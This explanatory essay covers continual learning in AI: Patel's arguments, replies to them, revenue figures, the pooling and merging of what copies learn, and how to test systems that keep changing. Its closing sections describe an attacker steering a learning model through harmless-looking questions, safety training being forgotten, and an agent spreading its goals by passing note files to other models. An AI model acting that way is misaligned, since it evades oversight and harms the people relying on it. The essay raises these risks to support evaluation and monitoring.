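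He compares written notes to a music school where each student tries the saxophone once and leaves instructions for the next, who has never touched one. No instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try. The comparison works for skills that people can't put into words. It fits a language model newly assigned to bookkeeping less well, because its training already covered a great deal about bookkeeping.

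If AI progress had stopped in June 2025, Patel would have expected less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment to disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any office job as easily and quickly as a person.

On 2 December 2025, Patel added an argument about small, local skills in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a biologist who told an AI researcher that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that nobody would build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, whereas a new employee just picks these things up.

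In the same essay, Patel points out that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel. He thinks this would be pointless if models would soon be able to learn such skills on the job. But he concedes that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it, so the spending is weak evidence about how well models can learn.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast in November 2025, according to Transformer. Sutskever said that people also lack most knowledge and rely on continual learning to make up for it. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to develop AI that learns as well as a person.

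### Why existing methods might be enough

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025). He considers today's systems AGI already, and writes that continual learning in Patel's sense "actually doesn't matter for the trajectory of AI progress". He expects further scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". He also thinks researchers will eventually solve continual learning, but expects the result to be a new type of AI.

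Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". In February 2026, he told Patel that it might not be a barrier at all. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". Amodei has a commercial interest in expectations of rapid AI progress, although he called in that essay for a slower pace.

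*The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which Patel published in summer 2026, sets out the companies' reasoning before disputing it. The companies reason that new employees often need six months to become productive, and that if a context window could hold six months of work experience, a model could learn from it with its weights fixed.

Whether they would fit depends on how the company records them. Six months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,040 hours. If the bookkeeper read and heard 2,000 words an hour, a transcript would have about 2 million words, or roughly 2.8 million tokens, which is not far beyond the largest windows of early 2026. But Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens, so a video record would take about a billion tokens. At 0.33 MB per token, the key-value cache for that record would take up about 340 terabytes.

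Patel objects that a cache can't keep growing, and that people learn by compressing their experience, which helps them generalise. He calculates that Llama 3 70B stores 35 million times as much data per token of context as its weights stored per token of training text. But this ratio doesn't measure how useful the stored information is. In most of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, models reasoned better from facts in context than from the same facts learned through ordinary fine-tuning.

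Patel also says Amodei told him that models may do worse in long contexts because companies train them on shorter ones. Patel infers that skills learned on short tasks may not carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

Some of the failures that keep companies from using AI are not caused by a lack of on-the-job experience. If a METR contractor finishes an unfamiliar task in three hours and a model can't, the model isn't failing because it lacks six months of experience at the company.

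Another reply is that AI will need continual learning, but companies could use existing training methods to build an AI researcher, then run a million copies of it to work out how AI can learn from experience. In his December essay, Patel calls this "super implausible" because people have been looking for the algorithm behind general intelligence for most of a century, and the copies would lack a basic ability that children have.

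Patel's objection is not decisive, because researchers can design a system with an ability they lack themselves. AI researchers can also test an idea by training a model and measuring how well it learns. The objection is stronger if the solution requires a long series of insights, each based on an understanding of why earlier attempts failed, because notes may preserve that understanding poorly.

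Even if AI needs a fundamentally new method, the wait could be short. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates it with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one common form, if a period has lasted a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

a / (a + t)

The transformer dates from 2017, nine years before the essay. The chance of another three years without an equally important advance is 9/12, or 75 per cent, so the chance of one in that time is 25 per cent. Counting from the start of modern deep learning in 2010 gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance of that size within about five years.

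The essay adds that companies could scale up a new method quickly because they already have the computing power. But the formula uses only the age of the current method, not how hard the problem is, and the next big advance might solve a different problem.

### The evidence so far

Patel's December essay proposes revenue as a test of the economic claim. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that companies would pay trillions for AI systems that could do the same work. He estimated that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times too low to match that level. He expected significant progress on continual learning by 2030, with revenue in the hundreds of billions.

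Revenue is well ahead of that schedule. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Together, the figures come to about $135 billion a year, or about 0.45 per cent of knowledge workers' wages if those total $30 trillion.

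As far as is publicly known, both companies built these businesses on models with fixed weights. That counts against the claim that AI must keep updating its weights to be widely useful. But it doesn't show that fixed-weight models can replace most office workers, which Patel doubts.

McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, fits his doubts better. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Companies that already benefited could have gained more without changing that figure, and it doesn't show whether agents' inability to learn was the obstacle.

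Patel rejects the usual alternative explanation, that companies take years to adopt any new technology. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI system that worked like a person would be easier to bring in than a new employee because it could read the company's messages and documents in minutes. Still, a company may have to change its security rules and legal responsibilities before it can give software an employee's powers, however well the software learns.

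Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised it. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. If it is roughly right, AI systems can take over a substantial part of AI research without weight-based learning after release. But the first quarter of the work may be the easiest, and it may not include choosing which questions to study. In the two tests of open-ended research by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors rejected the agents' results.

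None of these figures is directly about open-ended science. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts are closer to it, but most of them appear to build on human mathematics rather than on one another.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest dated forecast, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. No public evidence shows that this had happened by late 2026. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which Patel published on 7 August, still treats it as a future development.

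Douglas could count the "dreaming" features, which reorganise notes, as satisfying, and companies may have made more progress in private. Patel's December 2025 forecast looks closer so far. He expected a company to release a partial version in 2026 and thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

### What copies could learn from one another

Copies of a model could in principle combine what each had learned, giving one system experience in many jobs at once, whereas a human bookkeeper can't transfer her experience directly to a thousand colleagues.

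Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent do the accounts of 1,000 companies, and each learns about 100 lessons a month. If every lesson were different, pooling would produce 100,000. In practice, many copies would learn the same things. If there are M possible lessons and each of N copies has a chance p of learning any given one, the expected number of different lessons is

M × (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

The table compares three cases. The second has only 10,000 lessons, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance of learning any one of them. In the third, each copy learns about 50 of 100 common lessons and 50 of 50,000 rare ones.

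| Copies | No overlap | 10,000 equally likely lessons | Common and rare lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 956 | 598 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6,340 | 4,860 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | almost 10,000 | 31,715 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 50,098 |

If there are 10,000 equally likely lessons, the first 1,000 copies learn nearly all of them, and another 9,000 copies add almost nothing. When some lessons are rare, extra copies remain useful for longer, but going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 still adds only 58 per cent to what they learn.

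In the third case, 1,000 copies learn 317 times as many lessons as one copy, but the practical benefit is smaller because each rare lesson seldom matters. In the second month, a copy again meets about 100 situations that call for a lesson. It already knows what to do in about 25 of them if it has learned alone, or about 82 if the copies have pooled their lessons. A copy learning alone would need 1,000 months, or 83 years, to reach that level.

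These lessons are independent. When a lesson depends on an earlier one, a copy can't learn it until some copy has learned the first and shared it. The number of rounds of learning and sharing therefore limits how long a chain of dependent lessons can get, just as Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding copies to one project. Pooling once a month gives many lessons but few rounds in which one copy can build on another's conclusions. Daily pooling would allow about 30 rounds a month.

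Many lessons are also useful in only one company or are confidential. The bookkeeper's company would not want its agent to reveal its supplier prices to competitors.

### Merging the updates

Changes to weights are hard to combine. For example, two copies of the earlier model, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both start from the weights (1, 1). One learns that the input (1, 0) should give 3 and moves to the weights (3, 1). The other learns that the input (1, 1) should give 6 and moves to the weights (3, 3).

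The weights (3, 3) give the right output for both inputs, but simple ways of merging the copies don't produce them. Averaging the copies gives (3, 2), which outputs 5 instead of 6 on the second input. Adding both changes to the original weights gives (5, 3), which outputs 5 and 8 instead of 3 and 6. With 1,000 copies, averaging would shrink a change found in only one copy to a thousandth of its size, so rare lessons would be weakened the most.

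Training one model on all the copies' experience avoids this, but requires access to their records and more computation. Patel's December essay describes a related suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents bring their experience back to a central model, which learns from all of them by distillation. Notes are easier to combine because a harness can put them in one library, but the harness then has to find the relevant ones and handle contradictions between them.

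The examples of shared learning from live use are much narrower. According to Patel, the model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from more than 400 million requests a day. Every request trains it on the same thing, whether the user accepted an edit. Learning one company's habits from a few hundred sessions would take a method that needs far less data.

Success would also change the competition between AI companies. In December 2025, Patel expected rivals to copy any breakthrough quickly, so that no company would get far ahead. In August 2026, he predicted that the leading company's advantage would grow, since more users would give its model more experience to learn from. Both forecasts could be right if rivals can copy the method but not the experience. Customers would also find it harder to change supplier, because a new agent would lack what the old one had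 learned from months of work in their business.

### Could the gain come suddenly?

Some writers expect AI's abilities to jump suddenly once models can keep learning. They call this an overhang, meaning a stock of unused ability that one missing piece could release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that models already have the main ingredients. The essay notes that leading models score above 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science on which experts score about 70 per cent, and that a context window of 128,000 tokens holds the text of a 300-page book. But models lack a way to move what they learn in context into their weights. With one, a model could combine months of work experience with more knowledge than any employee has.

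The essay compares this to the reasoning models of late 2024. Reinforcement learning let models think for longer, and the time horizons METR measures then grew faster. In a June 2025 essay, Patel makes the even stronger claim that a model able to learn during use might quickly become a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms.

There are several objections:

- **The stored knowledge may not be easy to use.** In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models knew two facts and still couldn't combine them without writing out their reasoning. A path from context to weights wouldn't fix that by itself.
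- **Models may not have been trained to learn from experience.** A commenter on the essay points out that the long texts used in training are mostly books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting feedback and improving.
- **Personal weights are expensive to run.** A chip works efficiently when thousands of users share the same weights. Patel's August essay estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 should produce more than 2,400 sequences at once, and that one person with a private set of weights might lose efficiency by a factor of 100 or more. Large companies could generate enough work for their own version, and small adapters would reduce the problem.
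- **Progress may come in stages.** In December 2025, Patel compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which researchers are still improving.

The last objection applies to the technology more than to its economic value. If an agent can do 19 of a bookkeeper's 20 duties, the company may still need her for the twentieth. A small improvement that let the agent do that duty too could greatly raise what the company would pay for it. Gradual improvement in learning could therefore cause a sharp change in employment, although jobs would probably reach that point at different times.

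### Testing a system that keeps changing

Companies test a model before release and assume the results describe the model people will use. This assumption is weaker if the model learns from its users. At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to Transformer. In a 2026 ICML talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan pointed out that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single unchanging model.

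Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), describe the problem with a state z, which includes a system's past inputs, memories and weights. When the system receives an input x, its possible outputs have the probabilities

p(output | z, x)

In a frozen system z never changes, so a test on x also describes later answers to x. In a system that learns, z changes with experience, and two copies that passed the same test can later behave differently. The change can be hard to predict even when nobody intends harm. In one case the paper cites, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality also made it mention goblins more often. A coding agent that helped a security researcher might become better at attacking computers. An attacker could also steer a system, for example by asking a series of chemistry questions that each look harmless.

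Ideally, a developer would repeat all the tests after every update. But if 10,000 customers each had an agent that learned daily, and the developer ran 1,000 test scenarios on each, that would take 10 million runs a day. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating the whole course of learning instead:

1. Before release, developers run copies through many simulated sequences of experience, both ordinary and hostile. They record how abilities and tendencies change, and how often a copy becomes dangerous.
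2. After release, monitoring software uses a system's recent experience to forecast how its behaviour will change, so that people can intervene early.

The researchers acknowledge that their proposal may run into fundamental limits. An agent's actions affect what it experiences next, and small differences between two copies could grow until forecasts fail. They recommend starting with today's agents, which already change through their notes.

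Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) argues that a trustworthy agent needs to be evaluated again when its skill or memory files change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) recommends testing how robots change over time, including after changes to their bodies.

Patel concludes in his August essay that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single check before release, and that governments should not fix the rules now. The second point doesn't follow from the first, since a law could require both a check before release and regular inspections afterwards.

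The risks depend on where the system stores what it learns. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that the effects of safety training are stored in the same weights as everything else a model has learned. If new training can make a model forget how to do arithmetic, it can also make the model forget to refuse harmful requests. Restoring earlier weights would undo the damage but also remove the useful lessons learned since.

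*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that readable, limited updates such as notes are safer overall, because they leave the original safety training in place and people can read, filter or delete them. But notes can still change how a model applies its training, and a false or harmful idea can spread quickly when many agents share one memory. Testing is also difficult, because testers would have to invent realistic notes from months of work that hasn't happened yet.

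Notes may be more dangerous than weight updates in one respect. An agent trying to spread its goals could copy a few small files and give them to another model if everything it had learned was in text, whereas it would have to steal very large files to copy what it had learned in its weights.
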